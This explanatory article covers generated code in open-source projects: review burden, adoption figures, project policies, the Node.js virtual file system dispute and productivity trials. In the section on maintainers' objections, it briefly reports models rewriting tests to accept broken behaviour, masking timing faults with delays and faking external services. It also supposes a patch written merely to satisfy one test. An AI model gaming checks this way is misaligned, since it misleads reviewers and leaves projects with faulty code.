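# Code written by language models in software projects: prototypes, bug finding and the rules against unreviewed submissions

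## How projects accept code, and what language models changed

In an open-source software project, anyone may read the code, copy it and propose a change, but only the maintainers, who are responsible for keeping the software working, may accept one. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of either on request, have made changes much quicker to propose. A fix that used to take an evening can now take a minute, but checking it still takes somebody who knows the project. This imbalance has led to a dispute over generated code, meaning code that a language model mainly produced, whether or not a person has checked it since. The dispute is about which uses of generated code help a project and which only move the work onto someone else.

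Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, because people there propose, reject and argue about code in public. Companies review code in much the same way but rarely publish the records.

### One bug fix, from report to upkeep

In an invented but ordinary case, a handful of volunteers maintain a free family-tree program. A user tries to enter a birth on 29 February 2000, and the program rejects the date. Whoever wrote the date check remembered that years ending in 00 are usually not leap years but forgot that those divisible by 400 are. The user reports the problem on the project's page on GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code.

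A maintainer or a contributor now has to write the fix. A contributor is anyone who proposes a change, often an outsider with no standing in the project. Whoever writes the fix is usually unpaid. She finds the function, adds the missing one-line exception, and adds a test that checks that the program accepts 29 February 2000. She saves the work as a commit, a snapshot that records who changed what and why, then opens a pull request to submit the change to the maintainers for review. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, submit changes by emailing a patch instead.

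The project's servers then build the program and run all its tests. This uses some machine time but needs no one's attention unless something fails. A pass means only that the program still does what the tests cover.

Next, a maintainer reviews the code and questions the change before accepting it. The maintainer might ask whether there is a second date check in the part that imports old files, or whether the original author had a reason for the existing code. Review may take ten minutes for a one-line fix, or days for a large feature, with several rounds of questions and revisions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, explain that this process assumes that a patch has a human author who understands it, that someone can vouch for where it came from, and that contributors should put in effort of their own in return for reviewers' attention, which is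 scarce and often unpaid.

Many projects also ask contributors for a sign-off, a line with their name that affirms a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin. By signing, contributors state that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. The certificate concerns where the code came from, so a patch with a valid sign-off can still be wrong.

If the maintainer is satisfied, he merges the change into the main copy, and the project is then responsible for maintaining it. Suppose that years later somebody wants to enter 30 February 1712, which was a real date in Sweden. A maintainer will have to open that function again and work out what the line is for, and the contributor may no longer be around to explain it. Some maintainers are paid to do this by an employer that depends on the software, as is common in the Linux kernel. Others do it after work. Inside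 a company, the author and the reviewer are both paid, and their manager can tell the author to fix the code.

### What a model does along the way

In the older way of programming with a language model, the model suggests how to finish a line or block in the editor, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines the newer coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, toward a given goal. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends the model the task description. The model's reply may request a tool, for example to open a file, change a line or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, in some setups only after asking the user, then appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when a reply marks the task as complete.

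Given the leap-year report, an agent would search the code for the date check, edit it, run the tests, edit it again if a test failed, commit the change and perhaps open the pull request. Its user can approve each action or set the harness to accept them all. The agent often works in the background for a long time, so the user may be doing something else when the pull request is opened.

An agent can therefore do nearly all of the contributor's work. Augment Code, a company that sells coding agents, described in a customer guide what agents did as of July 2026. Agents led the planning of well-scoped tasks, coding, the first round of tests, the pull request and the replies to reviewers' comments. The major tools still required explicit approval before a merge, and the company could not confirm that anyone regularly let agents deploy and monitor software on their own. A vendor has little reason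 to understate what its product can do, so the guide is probably right that merges required approval.

An agent can type the sign-off line, but the line is a statement about legal rights, and a person or a company has to take responsibility for it. An agent can also help with repairs years later, but a maintainer must still decide to run it and judge the result.

A subtler limit of the loop is that the agent corrects itself using whatever feedback it gets, which for code is mostly tests. If the family-tree project's only leap-year test is for 29 February 2000, the correct rule passes, but so does a patch that just adds "or the year is 2000". That patch would still reject the birthday of a child born in Rome on 29 February 1600. A good current model would probably get this rule right, but a maintainer who sees only that the tests passed cannot tell which patch they have received, and real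 changes are seldom this easy to read.

### How much of the work a person did

"AI-generated" covers very different amounts of human effort, and much of the argument about generated code turns on that difference. It helps to keep four levels apart:

- Raw model output. The sender has not read, understood and tested it. Somebody pastes the bug report into a coding agent and forwards whatever comes out.
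- Output tested but not understood. The sender ran the program, saw it accept 29 February 2000 and looked no further. The patch that special-cases the year 2000 gets through here.
- Output read, understood and tested. The sender can say why the rule involves 400 and has tried 1600 and 1900 as well.
- Code written by a person with suggestions. The programmer decided what to change and where, and the model finished some of her lines.

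Several projects require contributors to understand the code they submit, and *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) gives examples. Ghostty, a terminal program, turns away contributors who cannot explain their changes without the help of AI tools. Selenium, a tool for testing websites, tells contributors "You are the author" and expects them to read and understand all AI-assisted output before they ask for a review. Hora and colleagues used a coarser scale when they classified projects' rules. They rated human involvement "high" if a project asked for human review, understanding, testing or something similar, and "low" if it permitted full automation. A project that asks only for testing can therefore be rated "high", even though testing is well below understanding on the scale above.

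It is also hard for maintainers to tell how much thought a contributor has given the code. Two people can submit the same line when one has thought about it for an hour and the other not at all. A label on a commit may show that an agent took part, but no label shows whether anyone read the result. Maintainers usually find out by asking a question and judging the answer, after they have already spent time on the submission.

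### Some words from the trade

The rejected birthday is a defect, a fault in code that makes it behave wrongly. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use. If the family-tree program sets aside room for a 200-letter surname and never checks the length, a file with a much longer surname could overwrite other memory, and an attacker could email that file to a victim. The file would also be a reproducer, a small program or input that triggers the fault so that others can confirm it.

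Static analysis means examining source code for faults without running it. For example, a tool might flag every place where the program copies text without checking its length. Some of these warnings will be false positives, meaning that the reported fault isn't real. A maintainer might spend half an hour on a flagged copy before finding that another function had already shortened the text.

A prototype is code that someone writes to learn whether or how something can be done, with no plan to maintain it. One of the volunteers might spend a day finding out whether the program could read scanned parish registers, then delete the code. Merge rate is the share of pull requests that a project accepts. If 100 arrive in a year and maintainers merge 60, the rate is 60%. The rate doesn't include the time maintainers spent refusing the other 40. That time is part of the review burden, which is all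 the time and attention maintainers spend judging submissions, accepted or not.

### How common generated code has become

Coding agents often leave traces in a project's public history. Some add themselves to a commit as co-author, and many read instructions from a file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that developers store with the code. Editor suggestions leave no traces there, so nobody can count them from outside. Robbes and colleagues searched for agent traces in 128,018 GitHub projects. Their later *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) repeated the search and added projects created after 29 August 2025. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives an October 2025 estimate.

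| Date of estimate | Projects | Share with traces of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | GitHub projects overall | 15–19% |
| 21 February 2026 | 128,018 projects | 22.20–28.66% |
| Early April 2026 | 127,670 older projects | 26.46–32.89% |
| Early April 2026 | 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 | 71.83–76.15% |

People usually quote these results as "close to 30%" of projects overall and "76%" of new ones. The 76% is the upper estimate, and it depends heavily on the traces agents leave behind. Robbes and colleagues found 7,680 new projects with agent files, or with settings telling the version-control system to ignore such files. Another 1,510 had no such file evidence but did have commits or pull requests that an agent had marked, bringing the total to 9,190 projects, or 71.83%. But agents can work without marking their commits, and only 73.23% of the projects with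 file evidence had any marked commit. If the same rate holds for projects without file evidence, about 2,062 of them used agents, rather than 1,510, and the total rises to 76.15%.

A trace also doesn't show how much a project uses agents. One instruction file is enough to count a project as an adopter, even if a person wrote nearly all of its code. The share of commits with an agent's mark is a better measure. Among new projects with traces, about 41% had an agent's mark on more than a fifth of their commits, compared with 21% of the older adopters. The new projects are also unusual. They have fewer contributors than the older ones, and many are themselves tools for AI agents. To enter the sample, a project needed at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. A project a few months old probably reaches the first two more easily with an agent, which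 would raise the adoption rate among new projects. The older projects are the better guide to what an established maintainer faces. Their adoption rate roughly doubled in six months, and Robbes and colleagues found in their first study that agents' commits tend to be larger than those people write alone, so maintainers have more to read in each one.

Companies report higher numbers, though they measure different things. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with its engineers reviewing the result. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives Microsoft's figure as 20% to 30% in some projects in April 2025. The closest thing to an industry-wide measurement is a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. In it, 1,149 technology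 professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns that the survey and Google's figure track different work.

The share of code written by models is a poor measure of how much people still had to do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that some components of AI research and development were becoming automated, but humans remained involved and the work from end to end had not sped up significantly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 showing that its agents' success varied widely by task. The agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs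 OpenAI's finished models.

Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in the office of Google Cloud's chief technology officer, described building a large feature with agents and ending up with an enormous pull request. She wrote that her team's bottleneck had shifted from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Her colleagues are paid to review code, but the volunteers behind the family-tree program are not. Adoption figures don't show whether those volunteers should welcome generated code. That depends on how often the code is faulty, how often the tests miss the faults, and how much work it takes to review, counting the submissions that maintainers refuse. It also depends on where a mistake would be found early and do little harm, as in a Saturday prototype, rather than years later in a date check that everyone had assumed was right.

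## Why maintainers object to unreviewed model output

The main objection to raw model output concerns time. The argument has four steps:

1. Language models have made it cheap to produce a change that looks finished.
2. Judging a change still takes somebody who knows the project.
3. The sender gains from submitting the change, while the maintainer pays for the judging.
4. Senders therefore submit more than maintainers have time to read, and good changes wait in the same queue as bad ones.

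*To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, as saying that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". This can cause trouble even when the generated code is good, because someone still has to check it, and a contributor who doesn't leaves all of that work to the maintainer.

### Reviewers' time as a shared pasture

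*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) calls the result a tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. In Hardin's example, several herders graze cattle on one pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the profit, but everyone shares the damage to the grass, so each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time and expertise. Somebody who submits ten unchecked patches may fill a public activity chart, collect a bug bounty (a payment for reporting a vulnerability) or impress an employer, and loses very little if maintainers reject nine of them.

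Baltes and colleagues earlier analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News threads in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", a common name for low-value generated submissions. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. The posts are good evidence of what these developers object to, but threads picked for that phrase attract people with a grievance, so they are a poor guide to how common the objection is.

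Maintainers object partly because bad generated code can look competent. A model might hide a timing fault by adding a short delay, or rewrite a test so that it accepts the broken behavior. One developer described a model that invented external services and then built stand-ins for them, so the code was internally consistent but connected to nothing real. A beginner's careless patch often looks careless, but a reviewer has to read patches like these closely to find the faults.

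The comparison with a pasture is loose in one respect, because a maintainer can close a pull request unread, although this loses any good changes in it. Hardin's herders also had no rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that kept shared resources going by setting and enforcing their own rules, and Baltes and colleagues adapt her principles to software. A project would decide, for example, what evidence a submission needs before review and require it from every contributor, whether or not they admit to using a model. Baltes and colleagues disclose that they used two coding agents to help draft the article, which is consistent with their view that contributors should check what they send, whatever tools they use.

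### What one merged change costs

Developers at LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers (programs that turn source code into machine instructions), call unreviewed model output an "extractive contribution", a term from Nadia Eghbal's 2020 book *Working in Public*. A contribution is extractive if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the benefit to the project's producers justifies. Eghbal's example was a pull request too complex or unwieldy to review, given its potential value, and the definition doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. An earlier draft of LLVM's rules also applied the label to any contribution that needed significant revision. The final policy includes a "golden rule" that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the work maintainers put into reviewing it.

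A hypothetical example shows how quickly a project can start to break that rule. Suppose the family-tree project receives ten pull requests a week, half of them good, and each takes an hour to review. The maintainers spend ten hours and merge five changes, or two hours per merge. Now suppose forty arrive and only 15% are good. The maintainers spend forty hours and merge six changes. That is thirty more hours of review for one more merged change, and the average rises to 6.7 hours per merge.

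A quick first look saves a lot of time. If a maintainer spends five minutes on each of the forty pull requests and correctly discards thirty, the first look takes 3 hours 20 minutes and the remaining ten take ten hours. The maintainer then spends an average of 2.2 hours for each of the six merges.

| Invented week | Hours of review | Changes merged | Hours per merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submissions, half good | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
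| 40 submissions, 15% good | 40 | 6 | 6.7 |
| The same 40; first look discards 30 bad ones | 13.3 | 6 | 2.2 |
| The same 40; first look discards only 10 bad ones | 33.3 | 6 | 5.6 |
| The same 40; first look discards 28 bad and 2 good | 13.3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 40 submissions, half good | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |

If a review takes an average of *t* hours and the project accepts a share *p* of submissions, each merged change takes *t*/*p* hours of review. Reading submissions is worthwhile when *p* × *v* is greater than *t*, where *v* is the value of an accepted change in maintainers' hours, minus later upkeep. If a merged change is worth four hours and a review takes one, the project breaks even when it accepts a quarter of submissions. At 50%, the submissions are worth twice the time spent reviewing them. At 15%, the maintainers would do better not to read them at all, unless they have a quick way to sort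 them.

When model output looks competent, maintainers lose a quick way to sort good patches from bad ones. The fourth row of the table shows that most of the benefit disappears when bad patches look good enough to pass a five-minute check.

Better models should raise the share of good submissions, but that alone doesn't solve the maintainers' problem. In the last row, each merge takes the same two hours as before, but the week's review still takes forty hours, and the maintainers may have only ten. Something similar happened at curl, a tool for transferring data. Baltes and colleagues cite its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, who reported in October 2026 that invented security reports had largely disappeared. Accurate AI-assisted reports still arrived in high volume, and many were hundreds of lines long.

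### Replies to the cost argument

Many developers think a project should judge the code and ignore where it came from. Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, took roughly this position in a vote in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, the winning option encourages people to disclose AI assistance but doesn't require it. Debian still judges contributions as it did before, and the person who submits one is responsible for its quality and licensing. Springer's *Should AI implement core features in critical software?* also argues that rejecting code because of its origin is unrealistic, since maintainers can hardly check where it came from.

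That argument works well against a ban, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about maintainers' time, because judging the code is the slow part. A maintainer with forty pull requests has to decide which ones deserve an hour, and it would help to know beforehand whether the sender has read the change. Since nobody can verify that, Baltes and colleagues would have projects look for evidence that a tool can check. For instance, a new test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new. This check would catch a test that passes even without the fix, but not the leap-year patch that makes an exception only for the year 2000. Such evidence can reduce the number of pull requests to review, but someone still has to review the rest.

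Software projects received bad submissions long before language models existed. LLVM's developers write in LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* that the project had always received nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal policy against them. During 2025, however, they saw the number of LLM-assisted ones rise. Even a bad patch used to take some time and skill to produce, which kept the numbers down, but with a language model the same person can now produce several quickly.

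Models can do some of the reviewing too, and this argument gets stronger as they improve. If a model did the first look in the example, made no mistakes and took none of the maintainers' time, each of the six merges would take 1.7 hours, less than before the extra submissions arrived. However, Baltes and colleagues note GitHub's warning that its Copilot review tool can miss faults and report ones that aren't real, so a person has to check its comments. A model may also repeat the errors of the model that wrote the code. If the first look rejects two good changes, the time per merge rises to 3.3 hours, and two people who did their work properly are annoyed. Baltes and colleagues would use models for jobs whose results a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports. They would let a tool close submissions on its own only after the project had measured its error rate and found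 it acceptable.

Maintainers can also prompt a model themselves, so a stranger's raw output is less useful to them than it looks. Suppose a maintainer spends ten minutes giving the same bug report to a coding agent and an hour checking the result. If the first attempt works, the fix has taken 1 hour 10 minutes, less than in any row of the table. If it doesn't, he can correct the agent directly. With a stranger's pull request, he has to write a comment, which the stranger pastes into a model before pasting back the answer. One reviewer in the posts that Baltes and colleagues collected complained that such contributors were using reviewers to understand the output and "give it the next prompt".

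A short report with a reproducer gives a maintainer most of what an outsider can offer, and a patch that the outsider hasn't read adds little to it. The outsider may have found the bug, own the unusual machine on which it appears, or have the data that triggers it. They may also have paid for a model that a volunteer maintainer can't afford, or may prompt an agent to fix a small bug that the maintainer might otherwise leave open for years. But even good reports lose value when many people generate the same one. On the Linux kernel's security list, people running the same tools reported the same bugs until the list became "almost entirely unmanageable", in the words of Linus Torvalds, who leads the project.

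### What is lost when the sender doesn't understand the change

Time is at stake, and so is responsibility for the code. If the sender of a patch never understood it, only the reviewer can answer for it, and the reviewer made none of the choices in it. QEMU is a program that imitates computer hardware so that software for one machine can run on another. Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, a proposed change to the project's rules, wrote that a reviewer can no longer assume the submitter has reasoned through every line, and that this may make review harder.

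Maintainers have always had to puzzle over code whose contributors had disappeared. A model can now explain unfamiliar code in seconds, so Bonzini's claim that AI does nothing to make a patch easier to understand is too strong. But a model can't recover a person's reason for writing the code that way if no person had one. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, raised a related worry about documentation. Comments and manuals should record what developers intended. If a model writes them from the code, they will faithfully describe what the code does, including its faults, and a later reader won't be able to tell which behavior was intended.

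This objection applies only to code that the sender doesn't understand, whether it is raw output or code that somebody has tested without reading. A contributor who can explain a generated change has fully answered the objection, as LLVM's developers recognize. They allow any tool, but the contributor must read the output before submitting it, counts as its author and should be able to answer questions about it.

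Projects also use review to train people. According to LLVM's developers, open-source maintainers would often review any change sent to them because it showed interest from a possible long-term contributor. They were willing to spend more time on a patch than it saved. A beginner's fix might save the project twenty minutes and take two hours of explanation, but one beginner in twenty might become a maintainer. If the beginner pastes the explanation into a model and sends back whatever it produces, the maintainer has spent two hours without teaching anyone anything.

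A newcomer can avoid this by using a model sparingly, for example to find the right file, and then working out the fix. LLVM's developers advise newcomers to start with small contributions that they can fully understand. They also forbid anyone to use AI tools to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which are rarely urgent and are kept as practice for newcomers. An experienced developer who fixes ten of them with an agent may submit ten correct patches but leave newcomers nothing to practice on. For these issues, the concern about newcomers therefore applies to all generated code, even if somebody has reviewed it carefully.

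### Copyright, sign-off and the ethics of the models

Language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training code, which creates a copyright problem that careful reading can't settle. A contributor who understands every line of a patch still can't tell whether some of those lines were copied from another program. They may therefore be unable to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin in good conscience. Signers certify that they have the right to submit the code because they wrote it at least in part, based it on work under a suitable license, or received it from someone else who certified it.

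QEMU's developers took the strictest position in 2025, when QEMU's *[PATCH v5 3/3] docs* set out a policy of declining any contribution they believed to contain AI-generated content. They reasoned that the certificate requires contributors to understand the copyright and license status of what they submit, and that nobody could state that status for a model's output. Training data commonly includes large amounts of code under restrictive terms. Even if it were all open source, the licenses would vary, and some would conflict with QEMU's.

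In a revision posted in May 2026, Bonzini kept the concern but lowered the estimate of the risk. Projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and companies such as Red Hat, his employer, had judged the risk acceptable. But QEMU is a community of individuals without corporate legal backing, and even an unfounded claim could distract them for a long time. Bonzini also doubted that attentive contributors could spot copied code. He therefore proposed allowing generated material that the project could easily remove later: tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Generated core code that other parts depend on would need a maintainer's prior agreement.

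Maydell questioned that exception, arguing that a maintainer could reasonably choose to spend their own review time, but shouldn't be able to waive the limit for everyone if it exists so that QEMU can remove tainted code. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might judge some code so specific to QEMU that a model was very unlikely to have copied it from elsewhere. That may be right for code that merely connects two parts of QEMU, but it's less convincing for a general-purpose algorithm, which may exist in many other projects.

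Other projects leave copyright problems to the contributor. LLVM's developers require contributors to make sure they have the right to submit their code under the project's license. They add that regenerating copyrighted material with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright, and that they will delete offending code as they always have. This rule settles who is responsible for an infringement, but it doesn't help the contributor find one before submitting. Projects still have to guess how likely a claim is and how much damage it would do. Bonzini's terms seem sensible for a group of volunteers, while a large company can take more risk.

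Some people object to the models themselves. They argue that AI companies trained the models on copyrighted works and unattributed open-source code without permission, or that projects shouldn't come to depend on tools that require a subscription. These objections apply to all generated code, whether or not it works, so better models and more careful contributors won't resolve them.

Blanket bans also do harm, partly to people whom projects want to attract. Tsirkin welcomed allowing generated documentation because AI is "super helpful for non native speakers". A newcomer may also need help navigating a large codebase. These are good reasons not to ban the tools, but they don't justify submitting unreviewed output. LLVM's developers allow tools for translation and copy-editing because somebody can understand a change and still need help describing it in English.

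### The Node.js pull request

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, mostly on servers. In 2026 its developers argued for months over a very large generated change. Its author said he had read all of it, so the case shows the difference between objecting to unreviewed output and objecting to generated code in general.

On 22 January 2026 Matteo Collina, a member of the Node.js technical steering committee, opened a pull request for a virtual file system, which lets a program treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. In *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026), he disclosed that he had used "a significant amount of Claude Code tokens" (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent) and had reviewed all the changes himself. The change had almost 14,000 lines when he announced it in *why nodejs needs a virtual file system*, on the blog of Platformatic, a company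 he co-founded, and almost 19,000 by mid-March. About half of the lines were tests.

In *The DCO Debate* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), Collina wrote that the agent did the repetitive work of covering every file operation, setting up tests and writing documentation, while he designed the architecture, checked every line and corrected the agent's mistakes. He said he understood what every part did and why, so by his account the code was far from raw model output. Developers already wanted the feature and had collected requirements for it four years earlier. Collina wrote that without AI the work "simply wouldn't have happened".

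Other Node.js developers also reviewed it and found things Collina had missed. On the first day, Joyee Cheung pointed out that the design seemed to overlook much of what users had asked for in those earlier requirements. Another reader noticed that virtual files could end up with the same numbers as real ones. An operating system gives each open file a number, and the new code numbered its virtual files from 10,000 upwards to avoid clashes, but Linux can use those numbers for real files too. One reviewer guessed that Claude had taken the figure from a default limit on macOS, while Collina replied that it was the limit on his own Linux machine. He then adopted a safer scheme that another project already used.

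In a separate Node.js issue, opened when the change was close to merging, a participant listed further faults and marked one as critical. Node.js can restrict which files a program may touch, and the new code intercepted file requests before that check ran. These faults show that a reviewer can't safely treat an author's own reading as a substitute for review, even when the author is a senior developer who knows the code. They don't show that the agent did worse than a person would have, since a programmer writing 19,000 lines by hand would also make mistakes.

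The petition *No AI code in Node.js Core* followed in March. Node Weekly (2026) names longtime contributor Fedor Indutny as one of the people behind it, and Yang and colleagues count more than 80 signers. The signers asked the steering committee to vote against AI-assisted development and refuse generated rewrites of Node's core. They acknowledged Collina's standing and quoted his disclosure, so they weren't accusing him of hiding anything or of submitting code he hadn't read.

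The first dispute was over sign-off. One developer argued that Collina couldn't certify the origin of code from a model that may have learned from incompatibly licensed programs. Calling the model a tool didn't help, he said, because the copy command is also a tool, and copying a file with it doesn't change the license. Collina answered that the certificate concerns responsibility, which he had accepted. He cited Red Hat's view that the certificate never required every line to be the contributor's own creative expression, and the Linux kernel's rule that a human must sign. The OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js, consulted its lawyers and had no objection to AI-assisted contributions under the certificate, though this couldn't establish where any particular line came from.

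By then the petitioners saw the certificate as a small part of the problem. They objected to how AI companies had obtained their training data, and feared that new contributors would understand the core less well. They also wanted reviewers to be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription. More careful review by Collina would not have resolved the objection about training data. He argued that AI companies were giving something back, and mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had given him free subscriptions, though he had paid for those he used on this change. Free subscriptions for well-known maintainers do little for the thousands of other people whose code the companies used.

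Many developers cared more about the size of the change than about the use of AI. Node Weekly summarized the mood on Reddit as largely in favor of using AI and against pull requests of more than 10,000 lines, whoever writes them. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need more than 47 hours to read 19,000 lines. Collina's reputation made it likely that the project would eventually accept the change, and the feature might well have been worth the time. The change therefore wasn't clearly extractive in Eghbal's sense, but volunteers would still have had to find the hours to review it.

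Collina at first defended the pull request's size. The code had to hook into more than 164 places in existing functions, and he thought it extremely hard to check the design apart from its use. But on 6 May he split off a smaller pull request that added the module without connecting it to the rest of Node.js. *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)* (du Hamel, 2026) lists it among the changes released in June, along with a second one that connected some of the existing file functions. LLVM's developers likewise recommend making an extractive contribution smaller or more useful. The original pull request may have made the split easier by serving as a very large prototype, a complete working version from which Collina could take the pieces.

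Node.js' virtual file system module remains experimental. Its documentation, *Virtual File System*, warns that the module is not a permission system and that users must enable it with a special option. *Node.js 26.8.0 (Current)* (du Hamel, 2026) records that in August the project added AI guidelines to its contributor instructions and documented a limit on open pull requests. Collina wrote the documentation for the limit.

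## Experiments comparing developers with and without a language model

The argument about maintainers' time depends on the assumption that a language model makes code much faster to write, and the argument about responsibility on the assumption that people who use one often don't understand the result. Researchers can test both assumptions by having some developers work with a model and others without one. If they assign developers at random, the two groups should be much alike in other ways, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the model.

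### Early trials and a measured slowdown

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports the best-known early trial, in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran the trial with its own researchers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by prompt, notes that the result of this single two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers.

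Cui and colleagues later gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among the 4,867 developers in the study, those with access completed 26% more tasks a week. The developers were doing their usual work, but the number of completed tasks can rise without more getting done, for example if developers split one change into three pull requests.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, avoided this problem in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without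 AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. The AI tools were those available from February to June 2025, and most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers compared how long the tasks took, including any changes the reviewer asked for:

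effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% estimate corrects for this.

The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterward they still thought it had. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the percentages work out as follows:

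| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| The developers' estimate afterward | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

These developers' forecasts were a fair guide to which tasks would take longest, and the measured result relies on hours they reported. But they misjudged how long a task done with the model would have taken without it, or the reverse, which nobody can observe. Later claims of large personal speedups have the same weakness. METR (2026) still considers surveys useful, but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

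Screen recordings showed that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, checking output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. This is plausible, since whoever wrote the family-tree program's date check could probably fix it faster than they could explain the problem to a model. However, Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to establish which causes mattered.

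They also wrote that the result didn't rule out large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code, or from better models in the same setting.

### The follow-up with newer agents

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so neither group's result rules out a small slowdown.

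The researchers nevertheless believe that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the trial probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

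Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. An agent saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, for a total saving of 24 hours out of 100. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving falls from 24% to 10%, or 8 hours out of 80.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Participants who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates speedups from about 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions. It uses values chosen to favor high speedups, to see how much the selection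 might be hiding, so 25% is not a best guess.

A more recent METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), avoids the problem by letting all participants use AI. They had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its earlier Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Such a large gain from changing only the model is a good reason not to apply the 2025 slowdown to current tools. But it comes from one task whose result can be timed, and because nobody worked without a model, the total gain from AI remains unknown.

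### When another developer takes over the code

Code that takes less time to write may still take more work overall if the next person struggles to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this in two phases in late 2024 and early 2025. In the first, developers added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 75 other developers code written with or without an assistant, which they then extended without AI.

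Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to change it, compared with 173 minutes for those who received code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant. The interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the assisted code could have been much easier to change or noticeably harder. Automated scores for code quality didn't differ significantly either. Borg works for CodeScene, which makes the scoring tool.

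This result is mild evidence against the fear that generated code is always hard to maintain. The researchers had wanted 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, so many of the times are estimates made afterward. The first developers also worked the way they preferred, so the two sets of code came from somewhat different groups of people.

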